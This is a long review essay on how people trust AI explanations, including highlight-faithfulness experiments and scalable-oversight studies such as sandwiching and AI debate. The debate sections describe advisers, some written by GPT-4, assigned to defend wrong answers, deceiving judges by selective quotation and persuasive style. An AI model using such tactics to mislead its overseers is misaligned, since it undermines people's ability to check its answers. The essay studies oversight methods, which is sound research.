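Doctors differ from students in age, work and much else besides medical knowledge. To isolate the effect of knowledge, Han and colleagues taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from females (males have black spots on their hindwings and thinner veins). This made the students the experts on this task and the doctors the lay people.

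The researchers taught both the doctors and the students to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species with a horizontal line across the hindwings, so the two groups should have behaved alike on this task. The last task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Nobody got a lesson for this one, so the doctors were the experts and the students were the lay people. If students who knew butterflies reacted like doctors who knew lungs, the cause was probably knowledge rather than profession.

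Each task had four images. For each one, participants first classified the image themselves. They then saw a highlight with a faithfulness score and rated the model from "reject" (−2) to "recommend" (+2), as if advising a company or regulator on whether to use it. The four images covered every combination of a plausible or implausible highlight with a high or low score.

The score runs from 0 to 1. In principle, a researcher makes many slightly altered copies of the image, builds a simple stand-in model from the explanation, and runs both models on every copy:

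faithfulness score = copies on which the two models give similar outputs ÷ all copies

The researchers told participants that each image involved a different model with 97% accuracy, but there were no models. They drew the highlights by hand and assigned extreme faithfulness scores, such as 0.05 or 0.95. Participants therefore only had to read a number and never had to detect faithfulness themselves. Han and colleagues devised the score because they knew of no existing single number that users could understand, so people who use real systems are unlikely to see such a score.

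### What changed each group's trust

This table averages the published comparisons. It shows how many points trust rose when the highlight was plausible instead of implausible, and when the score was high instead of low.

| Task | Group | Effect of plausible highlight | Effect of high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female monarch | Students (taught) | +1.28 | +0.28 |
| Male or female monarch | Doctors (not taught) | +0.08 | +0.63 |
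| Monarch or viceroy | Students (taught) | +1.55 | −0.03 |
| Monarch or viceroy | Doctors (taught) | +1.10 | +0.15 |
| Chest X-ray | Doctors | +1.46 | +0.47 |
| Chest X-ray | Students | +0.12 | +0.21 |

Plausibility mattered to people who knew the subject and hardly at all to people who did not. The expert–lay interaction was 1.2 points on male and female monarchs and 1.3 on X-rays, which is too large and too consistent to be chance. (Two of the test results printed for doctors on X-rays are almost identical to those for doctors on viceroys, probably through a copying mistake, but effects of this size would probably be significant anyway.)

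The results for faithfulness are much less consistent. On male and female monarch butterflies, the score affected lay people more than experts, while on X-rays it affected experts slightly more. Of the four comparisons Han and colleagues made of how lay people responded to the score, only the one from doctors looking at butterflies was significant after correcting for 36 tests. Neither comparison for students looking at X-rays was significant, so the claim that lay people rely on faithfulness has little support in the medical task. The comments do suggest that lay people rely on it, though. One student used the score for the lungs because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct", while a doctor called the highlighted area "more important than any F value stats".

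Han and colleagues also selected lay people in an odd way. To exclude anyone who knew the subject, they kept only those who classified all four images wrongly. Someone guessing between two answers would get all four wrong one time in 16, yet 18 of the 22 students qualified on X-rays and 20 of the 22 doctors on butterflies. Unless the survey had a "don't know" option, most of these people must have had the two answers the wrong way round, so a highlight on the right spot may have looked wrong to them.

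### When plausibility should count

If an explanation's faithfulness score is high, a user who knows the subject should consider whether the highlight is plausible. A highlight on the diseased part of the lung suggests that the model uses relevant evidence, while one on a label in the corner of the image suggests a shortcut. If the score is low, plausibility shouldn't matter, because the highlight reveals little about the model.

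The position of the highlight did matter to the experts. Even when a low score showed that the highlight misrepresented the model, doctors trusted the model 1.11 points more if the highlight marked the relevant part of the lung. The groups that had learned about butterflies showed similar effects of 0.95 to 1.47 points. This is the best evidence for the bias that Han and colleagues describe. Experts know enough to recognise a sensible highlight, and they trust the model more when they see one, even if the score is low.

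However, the doctors took some account of the score. On X-rays, plausibility had a larger effect when the score was high (1.81 points) than when it was low (1.11). With a plausible highlight, a high score raised doctors' trust by 0.82 points. This increase narrowly missed the strict cutoff for significance (p = 0.0026), but it was the score's largest effect in the experiment.

Han and colleagues are also too generous when they write that lay people "correctly" focus on faithfulness. A high score means that the highlight describes the model accurately, not that the model is good. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, which can give a wrong answer and faithfully explain the reasoning behind it. In the one significant result for lay people, the highlight marked an irrelevant part of the butterfly, and doctors without the lesson trusted the model 0.8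 points more if the score was high. But the high score meant that the model really did rely on that part. The doctors could read the score but didn't know enough about butterflies to see that the model was relying on something irrelevant.

Weak evidence from a real AI suggests that experts favour familiar reasons. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that when dermatologists agreed with the AI on a diagnosis, they trusted it slightly more if its reasons overlapped with their own. The correlation was only 0.087, so overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust.

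### What a short lesson cannot teach

Researchers can test whether knowledge causes a reaction by choosing whom to teach. Shen, Mack and Palmeri (2014) explain in *Studying real-world perceptual expertise* that studies of existing experts can't establish this as clearly, since experts may differ from novices in other ways. Han and colleagues could have taught a random half of each group about male and female monarchs, but they taught all the students and none of the doctors. Their most convincing comparison is between the doctors' results on the two butterfly tasks. Plausibility raised the doctors' trust by 0.08 points on the task without a lesson and by 1.10 points on the task with one.

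But Shen and colleagues warn that even weeks of training are only a proxy for years of experience, and the butterfly lesson taught a single visual rule. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* (Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues, 2017) describes a longer lesson. The researchers trained students without medical knowledge to spot broken hips on X-rays, telling them after each image whether they were right. By the researchers' estimate, the five best students could match qualified radiologists after about 52 minutes. The average student did not reach the level of radiologists in their first two years of training, even after 1,280 training images. The researchers also left out X-rays showing metal implants or fractures caused by tumours, so the students never saw some of the cases that complicate a radiologist's work.

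Knowing about exceptions can affect how someone judges an explanation. Someone who has just learned that male monarch butterflies have black spots will probably reject any highlight that marks something else. A radiologist may remember a patient whose disease showed up in an unusual place and be willing to consider that the model is right. Some researchers think that experienced physicians diagnose largely by recalling particular patients, while novices use general descriptions of diseases, although *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* notes that this is disputed. If they are right, a short lesson could make people rely more on textbook plausibility than real experts do. The X-ray task can't settle this, because Han and colleagues chose a simple distinction that anyone with a medical degree should know.

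### Trust and decisions

Han and colleagues measured trust, not accuracy. Participants classified each image before they saw the explanation and could not change their answer afterward, so the experiment doesn't show whether a plausible but unfaithful highlight leads doctors to make more mistakes.

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured decisions but not faithfulness. They used a test to class 83 of their 136 participants as bird experts and the other 53 as non-experts. Participants identified 12 birds, then saw an AI's answer with an explanation and could change their own answer. The AI was wrong about half of the birds. Some participants saw three example images with each answer. Either all three showed the species the AI had named, or most showed other species.

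When experts were right at first and the AI was wrong, the experts kept their answer 29% of the time if the examples matched the AI's answer and 57% of the time if they didn't. Matching examples may have made the wrong answer more convincing. But when the AI was wrong, examples that didn't match its answer showed the bird's true species about 60% of the time, so they may instead have confirmed the expert's answer. Whether written descriptions fitted the species the AI had named made no significant difference to how often experts kept a right answer.

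The published figures imply that non-experts identified only 6–8% of the birds correctly on their own. Like the physicians in the skin experiment, they had almost no correct answers that they could change to wrong ones, so the experiment can't show whether matching examples mislead experts more than lay people.

### Are more faithful highlights better understood?

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether people understand a model better when its highlights are more faithful. They recruited 200 people with university degrees through Prolific and gave them a task where prior knowledge could not help. Each participant saw a jagged curve that a simulated AI had sorted into class A or B. The AI used only one short stretch of the curve, in a different place each time, and chose A if that stretch contained a peak and B if it contained a valley. Similar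 peaks and valleys elsewhere on the curve did not affect the classification.

On each curve, a highlight marked the stretch the AI had supposedly used, and participants predicted the AI's answer. They had 20 practice curves with feedback, then 20 test curves without. For one group, the highlight covered exactly the right stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

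| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy in predicting the AI | Participants who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted the AI's output significantly better with fully faithful highlights (100% overlap) than with highlights that had 70% or 55% overlap. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a margin of error from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2.

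Baer and colleagues interpret the flat accuracy between 70% and 55% overlap as a sign of a threshold, below which further losses of faithfulness no longer matter. A simpler explanation is that accuracy at 70% overlap was only 4.4 points above guessing, so it had little room to fall. On an easier task, the same drop in overlap might reduce accuracy.

Even with perfect highlights, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the test curves correctly, and just 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. The highlights marked the part of each curve the AI used, but participants had to work out for themselves what it was detecting there. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 55% overlap, where accuracy was close to guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full overlap.

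These results are a reason not to rank explanation methods by automatic faithfulness scores alone. A large gap in scores between two methods may well matter to users, but a small one may not, and most people may still be unable to predict what the model will do even with the top-scoring method. Baer and colleagues describe earlier research by Colin and colleagues that compared real explanation methods on images and found no clear link between automatic scores and how well people predicted the model. On some sets of images, better scores were associated with worse predictions, possibly because the highlights were more complex. It is also unclear where real methods would fall on Baer and colleagues' scale, since overlap can be measured only when the right stretch is known in advance.

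The experiment can't show how such a ranking would work for experts, because it removed domain knowledge on purpose. Its AI was also always right, so a faithful highlight always pointed to the evidence for the right answer. If a real model relied on a label in the corner of an X-ray, the most faithful highlight would mark the label. A doctor would find that highlight implausible, even though it would be the one that exposed the model's reliance on the label.

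## Judges checking a language model's answers against quoted evidence

A highlight is easier to check when its source text is on the same screen and anyone can read it. *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues, 2022) tested highlights under these conditions and found that they made people slightly faster and more accurate at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In other experiments, people who could not see the text and had to rely on quotations chosen by an adviser still did well, especially when two advisers defended opposite answers. These people could have understood the text if they had seen it, and it is much less clear that quotations help people who lack the training to do so.

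### Highlights next to the full passage

Eisenstein and colleagues built a system that first highlights a short stretch of a passage, then answers the question from that stretch alone. The highlight is therefore the only part of the passage that the answer could have come from, although the model may also draw on facts from its training. A second version adds notes in square brackets so that the highlighted sentence makes sense by itself, as in "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun".

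Raters saw a question, the full passage and the system's answer, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. Some saw the plain passage, some saw it with the highlight, and others with both the highlight and the notes. Half of the 470 answers were wrong, and each answer got 18 ratings in each version.

The paper does not report the raters' training or background. Nobody rated more than 30 answers or saw more than one version, so the experiment needed at least 282 people per version, and they are unlikely to have been specialists. The task required careful reading but no subject knowledge.

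With the plain passage, raters took a median of 322 seconds for a set of five questions. Highlights saved about 21 seconds per set, and highlights with notes saved about 36. Both versions also raised accuracy significantly. The paper reports these gains only as changes in log-odds, 0.24 for highlights alone and 0.16 for highlights with notes. If raters were right 70% of the time with the plain passage, highlights alone would bring them to about 75% and highlights with notes to about 73%. The larger gain could not exceed about 6 percentage points at any starting accuracy. The two kinds of highlight did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy.

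The paper does not report raters' accuracy separately for right and wrong answers. But half of the answers were wrong, so accepting more answers indiscriminately would have left overall accuracy about the same. The overall gain therefore suggests that the highlights helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones.

One reason may be that raters didn't have to search the whole passage for evidence. They could start with the highlighted text, about an eighth of the passage, and read further only if it didn't settle the question. A bad highlight can also help raters spot a bad answer. For example, when asked who Fran's son was, the system highlighted a sentence that said Fran was the mother of Scrooge's nephew but didn't name him. If the answer gives a name, a rater can notice that the highlighted sentence doesn't contain it.

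The experiment may understate this second benefit. Eisenstein and colleagues used only questions on which the two-step systems gave the same answer as a system that read the whole passage. This left out cases in which a badly chosen highlight caused the mistake.

### Sandwiching

Eisenstein and colleagues' raters could have answered the questions themselves, given time. Researchers who study how to supervise very capable AI are more interested in questions that the supervisor could not answer. One way to test such supervision is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts check the results at the end.

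Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version in which an existing answer key replaced the experts. Participants chatted with a language model and then chose an answer. One task used exam questions, many of them on specialised subjects. The other used questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left time to search the story but not to read it.

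| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, accuracy | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, accuracy (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model, accuracy | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or untimed readers, accuracy (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |
| People alone, average confidence | 54% | 38% |
| People with the model, average confidence | 80% | 75% |

With the model's help, participants closed a little over half of the gap between them and the experts on the exam questions, and a little under two thirds on the stories. They were about as confident as they should have been on the stories but somewhat overconfident on the exam questions.

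The participants' notes suggest why. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the text. The exam questions came with no text to check, so they asked about each option separately, restarted the conversation and looked for contradictions. These checks can expose an inconsistent model, but they won't catch one that repeats the same mistake.

These results come from four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task for doing too well alone to count as a non-expert. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor could not do.

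### Quotations from a story the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions from the same collection of stories but did not let judges open the text. A judge saw a question and two possible answers, then exchanged messages with one or two advisers who had the story. In one version, a single adviser defended an answer the researchers had assigned, which was wrong half of the time. In the other, called debate, two advisers defended opposite answers. Advisers could quote short excerpts, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that advisers could not pass off invented ones as real.

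Most of the advisers and judges were members of a university debating team. In a second pair of conditions, GPT-4 wrote the advisers' messages. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-4-Turbo and used another model to pick the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each message. They trained 30 paid judges and kept the 21 who gave the best reasons and agreed most with the other judges' verdicts.

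| Advisers | Accuracy with no adviser | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

(The "about 50%" is an estimate from the judges' opening probabilities, which were nearly always close to even.)

Debate with good advisers made judges nearly as accurate as people who had read the story, whose accuracy was about 89% to 93% by the papers' estimates. In the debates between people, the judge saw only 3.5% of the text on average.

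An adviser defending the wrong answer can quote real sentences and leave out the one that refutes that answer. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, 52% of judges' mistakes with a single human adviser happened partly because the judges did not get the key evidence from such an adviser. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the figure was 74%. In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing sentence. Judges' mistakes in debates happened mostly because the adviser defending the right answer did not use the best evidence.

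This may also be why debate did not help when GPT-4 wrote the messages. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human advisers, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repeated. It was also poor at defending wrong answers, and judges were right more often when the single GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

Khan and colleagues also tested how the quotations and arguments in the advisers' messages each affected accuracy, but only with AI judges. These judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations and least accurate when they saw only arguments, because prose made it easier to defend a wrong answer. In a pilot-phase survey of 16 human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. These findings fit the skin experiment, in which free text persuaded lay people whether the AI was right or wrong,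 but nobody has shown that human judges would do better without the arguments.

The experiments show how well people judge an answer when someone else selects the evidence. They do not test faithfulness. The researchers told each adviser which answer to defend, so its messages could not explain how a model had reached that answer.

### An adviser who is wrong half of the time

The single adviser in these experiments is deliberately made wrong half of the time, and most people would not consult an AI that unreliable. How debate compares with a more reliable adviser depends on how often judges answer correctly when the adviser is right and when it is wrong.

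In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human advisers with the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, which left accuracy at 60%. If right and wrong assignments were equally common, accuracy with a right adviser must have been about 88%. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the adviser is right. One adviser then does as well as debate when:

88 × *a* + 60 × (1 − *a*) = 84

*a* = 24 ÷ 28 = 0.86

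An adviser that was right more than 86% of the time would therefore have led to higher average accuracy than debate, if judges had treated it the same way.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 68 people recruited through Prolific, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, first alone and then after a conversation with one or two advisers. GPT-4o wrote the advisers' messages and cited reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate between two advisers, but barely changed after a conversation with one, going from 61% to 60%.

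The published results for the single adviser can be regrouped by whether it was right. The two effects nearly cancelled out.

| Single adviser | Judge's first answer right | Judge's final answer right | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (218 conversations) | 62% | 84% | +22 |
| Wrong (230 conversations) | 61% | 37% | −23 |

By the same calculation as before, a single adviser that was right about 70% of the time would match debate. Today's models are right more often than that on many questions, so the average results don't show that people should always consult two advisers instead of one. The case for debate is stronger when the aim is to catch mistakes. Of the judges who started out right and then talked to an adviser defending the wrong answer, only 49% kept their answer. Mainstream judges kept it 40% of the time and sceptics 61%.

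Both thresholds assume that judges would question a more reliable adviser just as closely, which they may not.

### Lacking the text and lacking the skill

A judge who has not read a story lacks information but can understand it as well as anyone, so seeing the decisive sentence mostly closes the gap between judge and adviser. But a lay person who sees the decisive sentence from a physics paper may still not know what it implies or whether it matters.

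*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field answered 34% of GPQA, a set of science questions, correctly after an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access. Guessing would give 25%. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%. The outsiders could look up almost anything, so most of the remaining gap must have come from a difference in skill.

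Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a gap in access to the text, not a gap in skill. Khan and colleagues' list of judges' mistakes suggests why a gap in skill might lead to more of them. In 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Such cases should be more common in medicine or physics than in short stories, and a lay judge would be less able to make the inference.

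The closest test of a gap in knowledge found a smaller benefit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 lay people for a set of experiments on science and technology topics, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments and had no hidden text to quote. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, but it ended at about 50% when they had a single adviser instead of a debate.

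The rise in accuracy among people who read the debates is statistically significant, but their final accuracy of 58% may be no better than guessing. The published percentages imply that 92 people read the debates, which gives that figure a margin of error of about 10 points. They also started 10 points lower than the people with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. The difference between the two groups' final accuracies, 58% and 49%, could be due to chance.

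High confidence was also a weaker sign of a right answer than in Khan and colleagues' story experiment. Of the verdicts judges gave with at least 75% confidence, 94% were right in that experiment, compared with 74% in Carro and colleagues' experiments, which included some group discussions.

Accuracy after a debate fell from 84–88% with the stories to 70% with the COVID-19 claims and 58% with the science topics. The judges of the stories were debaters or trained annotators, while the others came from Prolific, but this difference in skill does not explain the whole decline. Many of Rahman and colleagues' judges also held strong views about COVID-19, whereas the judges of the stories had not read them and so had no strong views about them. Carro and colleagues' debates had no verified quotations, so their readers, who were not trained to assess the claims, could not check them either.

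Style may influence judges more when they cannot check the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changing how one side of a debate presented its case, without changing the facts, moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points.

None of these debate experiments compared domain experts with lay judges, so they can't show whether quotations help one group more than the other. An experiment could test this by giving both groups the same debates about, for example, drug interactions, with and without verified quotations from medical papers. If the quotations helped pharmacists much more than lay people, that would suggest that the results with stories do not carry over to specialised subjects. For now, it is reasonable to expect those results to carry over when any careful reader could understand the decisive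 evidence, such as the date on a contract, but there is little reason to expect this when recognising the decisive evidence takes training.

### The model's written-out reasoning

Chatbots often show a step-by-step reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, although many products show only a summary. A reader can follow the steps but can't check them against anything outside the text unless the steps include quotes from a source.

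Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that showing this text to users encourages them to defer to the AI. In their account, the text resembles human deliberation, which leads people to treat the model as something that can think. People then defer to the AI only if they also believe it knows more than they do. The marketing of AI and an older belief that machines are objective both encourage that belief. Lack and colleagues conclude that asking models to give users reasons for their answers should be actively discouraged.

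The paper has no experiment or data of its own. It reviews existing research, much of which did not test chains of thought. For example, it cites a study in which doctors saw explanations that contradicted medical facts, and some commented that the model must know something they didn't. It also reports that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI-written summaries click through to a source. Both findings are consistent with people deferring to AI, but neither comes from comparing people who saw a model's reasoning with people who did not.

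Lack and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that explanations help people reject wrong answers. This claim is too strong, because arguments for and against an answer seemed to help in the small exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, although the reasoning trace did not. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a one-sided account of the model's reasoning rarely helps people reject wrong answers.

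*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) measured how often people's final decisions agreed with an AI's. In one phase, participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked, so they sometimes had good reason to overrule it. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Showing reasoning had a modest but significant effect, but the length of the reasoning made almost no difference, which suggests that people responded more to the presence of reasons than to their detail.

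*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of thought and asked people to find them. People who agreed with the model's answer trusted it more and found fewer of the errors. Agreement may have made them read less carefully, but people who missed an error also had less reason to disagree, so we can't tell from the correlation which came first.

Linking each claim to its source would give readers something to check, as the verified quotations did in the story experiments. But a citation can also reassure people who never open the source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises controlled studies in which access to sources seemed to help people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even when the sources gave weak support.

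Readers who become more sceptical of an AI's answers may not rely on them any less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches the claims in an AI's answers about research papers with evidence from those papers. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with the interface than without it, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. The paper suggests, as one explanation, that several participants were short of time and made few changes to what the AI had written.

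## Why the same highlight informs one reader and not another

The same highlighted words in a product review may help a shopper and a professional moderator to very different degrees. Researchers have suggested four causes. The shopper may not know why the highlighted words matter. The highlight may not make the answer any easier to check. The moderator may be testing an opinion she already holds, while the shopper uses the highlight to form one. Finally, the highlight may give the shopper too much to take in and add nothing the moderator doesn't already know. These causes overlap, and few experiments can separate them, because hardly any have shown professionals and lay people the same highlights.

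### The missing step

A highlight shows readers where to look, but they have to work out why that part matters. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird identification app saw explanations with boxes around parts of a bird. One user objected that "very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet". Someone who did not know this would have had no reason to doubt a box around the feet.

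Experts can also notice what a highlight leaves out. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) asked legal experts about a tool that shows the important words of a document in black and the others in shades of grey. Eight said it resembled their own highlighting, but two warned about small words such as "at least" and about the difference between "must" and "may". A lay reader could easily skip a greyed-out "may" that determines what a contract requires.

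Lay people notice when a highlight comes without a reason, at least if they can compare it with a written explanation. Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* compared the two for fake reviews. One review mentioned buying a toy for a daughter at Christmas and for a son's birthday. The written explanation described this as a contradiction, although a parent could have bought two, while the highlights only coloured individual words. Participants rated the two on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). Average ratings on six questions ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. One participant asked for a short note beside the highlights "saying why they are relevant".

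The study did not measure whether anyone got better at spotting fake reviews. The researchers used a language model to write the sentences, told it to be convincing, and based its reasons on interviews about what shoppers find suspicious. The sentences were therefore likely to sound plausible to shoppers, whether or not the reasons were good.

In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues gave professional moderators highlights together with the reasons for them. Each of 25 moderators at Snapchat judged whether 2,400 posts broke the platform's rules. They saw a third of the posts without an explanation, a third with the general policy rule, and a third with labelled phrases. In a post that called immigrants parasites, for example, the labels would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

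The labelled phrases cut the average time per post by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while the policy rule made no difference. Nine moderators became significantly faster with the labels and three slower, but all three had seen the labelled posts first, before they were used to the material. Accuracy did not change significantly, even on the posts that the researchers had deliberately flagged incorrectly. Each of the 25 moderators judged 80 of these posts per version, which gives about 2,000 judgments for each version. This is much better evidence that explanations don't mislead professionals than the skin experiment, where the physicians had only a handful of correct answers to lose.

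If experts supply the missing step themselves, plain highlights should save them about as much time as labelled ones. Calabrese and colleagues did not test plain highlights, so their experiment can't show whether the highlighting or the labels made the moderators faster. They also didn't test lay people, although they thought explanations might be more useful to crowdworkers who had only just learned a policy.

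*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment by Wang and Yin that provides some evidence that knowledge matters. Two of the four kinds of explanation tested helped participants a little in judging when to trust the AI on a more familiar topic, but none helped on a topic they knew little about. The topics may also have differed in other ways. Ford and Keane describe another experiment, by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, in which explanations raised trust among domain experts but not among other people, though higher trust does not mean better judgment.

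If the missing step explains why highlights fail some readers, plain highlights should rarely help people who lack the relevant knowledge. They did help in *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021), where lay people who had misidentified a bird were shown which parts of it were most informative to an AI, and this helped them correct their mistakes. But their task was to find another photograph of the same species, so once they knew to look at the beak, for example, they could compare the beaks in the two photographs. They could take the missing step without knowing anything about birds.

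### A worked example

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its highlights look convincing in 90% of the cases it gets right. When it is wrong, its highlights convince an expert 30% of the time and a lay reader 85% of the time. All of these numbers are invented. They divide every 100 cases as follows:

| | Expert | Lay reader |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, highlight convincing | 72 | 72 |
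| Model right, highlight unconvincing | 8 | 8 |
| Model wrong, highlight convincing | 6 | 17 |
| Model wrong, highlight unconvincing | 14 | 3 |

An unconvincing highlight should make both readers doubt the model, but by very different amounts:

expert: chance that the model is right = 8 ÷ (8 + 14) = 36%

lay reader: chance that the model is right = 8 ÷ (8 + 3) = 73%

Now suppose the expert follows the model when she finds the highlight convincing and otherwise uses her own answer, which is right 70% of the time. She gets 72 cases right by following the model and 0.7 × 22 = 15.4 on her own, or about 87% overall. That is 7 points better than following the model every time.

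When a highlight looks unconvincing, a lay reader should override the model only if their own answer is right more than 73% of the time. A reader who is right 60% of the time would score 72 + 0.6 × 11 = 78.6% by overriding the model in those cases, and 80% by always following it. This reader should follow the model whether or not the highlight looks convincing, so the highlight doesn't help them decide.

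The expert's advantage comes mostly from judging the highlight well. A lay reader whose own answers were also right 70% of the time would still reach only 79.7% accuracy by overriding the model, while an expert whose own answers were right 60% of the time would reach 85.2%.

The example assumes that the expert is as accurate on the doubtful cases as on any others. If those cases are harder and her accuracy on them falls to 50%, her overall accuracy falls to 83%. Her advantage also shrinks as the model improves. If the model is right 95% of the time and the other figures stay the same, it is still right in 73% of the cases where the expert finds the highlight unconvincing. If she is right 70% of the time on her own, she too should then follow the model every time.

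### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only if they help people check the answer. It gives two examples with the same kind of highlight. In the first, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so a reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. In the second, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader has to go through the whole review to find the mistake.

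A good explanation can save a lot of work, much like a route drawn through a maze. Finding a way through may take a long search, but tracing a drawn route is quick. Tracing it can confirm that there is a way out but can't rule one out, because another route may work even if the drawn one runs into a wall.

Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from published experiments. In the five where the explanation allowed people to check the AI's answer, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence score.

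This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known. The five successes they count also include the 2019 Quizbowl experiment, whose baseline had no computer help, and the very small experiment by Bowman and colleagues.

The effort of checking an answer depends on the reader. As Fok and Weld acknowledge, people can check an answer only if they know what a right one looks like, so supplying the missing step is part of that effort. Their theory also suggests that a highlight should help experts and lay people equally when everyone can check the answer, and help neither group when nobody can. Highlights should favour experts only where they make checking easy for experts but not for lay people.

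Two studies of lay people fit the idea that explanations help when readers can judge the answer from the material in front of them. Ahn and colleagues asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Showing which factors had influenced an AI's prediction made little difference to trust or accuracy, and nobody can check such a prediction from a couple's ages and ratings of each other. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) tested highlights on texts that crowdworkers could read and judge for themselves. The best highlights made them faster on two of the three sets of texts, while bad highlights could lower their accuracy.

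Legal work fits the theory less well. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) recruited people with degrees in administration and law who worked in legal functions. They had seven minutes to decide whether a statement was consistent with a confidentiality agreement. A model that was right on about 89% of its test cases helped them. They could see the whole agreement, so they should have been able to check the model's answer.

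Highlights raised participants' accuracy from 84.2% to 87.0% when the model was right and lowered it from 26.9% to 14.8% when the model was wrong. The drop could easily be chance, since those two percentages would fit 7 right answers out of 26 and 4 out of 27. But there was no sign that highlights helped participants catch the model's mistakes, and in every version, participants using the model did worse than the model alone.

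A follow-up experiment suggests why. Participants saw only cases that the model had supposedly got wrong, and said whether the highlights had been useful. They mostly said that the highlights helped them find the relevant part of the agreement, but they still had to interpret the clause, which may take most of the effort. Participants were also sometimes right when they disagreed with the answer key. One researcher rechecked 29 of these cases and sided with the participant in 11. The published figures therefore probably understate how often legal professionals catch a model's errors.

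### Translators and people who cannot read the translation

Two experiments used highlights from the same program, XCOMET-XXL, which marks likely errors in machine translations. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct medical abstracts and social media posts in Italian or Dutch. Some saw XCOMET-XXL's highlights. Others saw highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty, highlights based on other professionals' corrections, or no highlights. No kind of highlight made the translators consistently faster, but those who saw highlights corrected 16–20% more of the 13 serious errors the researchers had planted.

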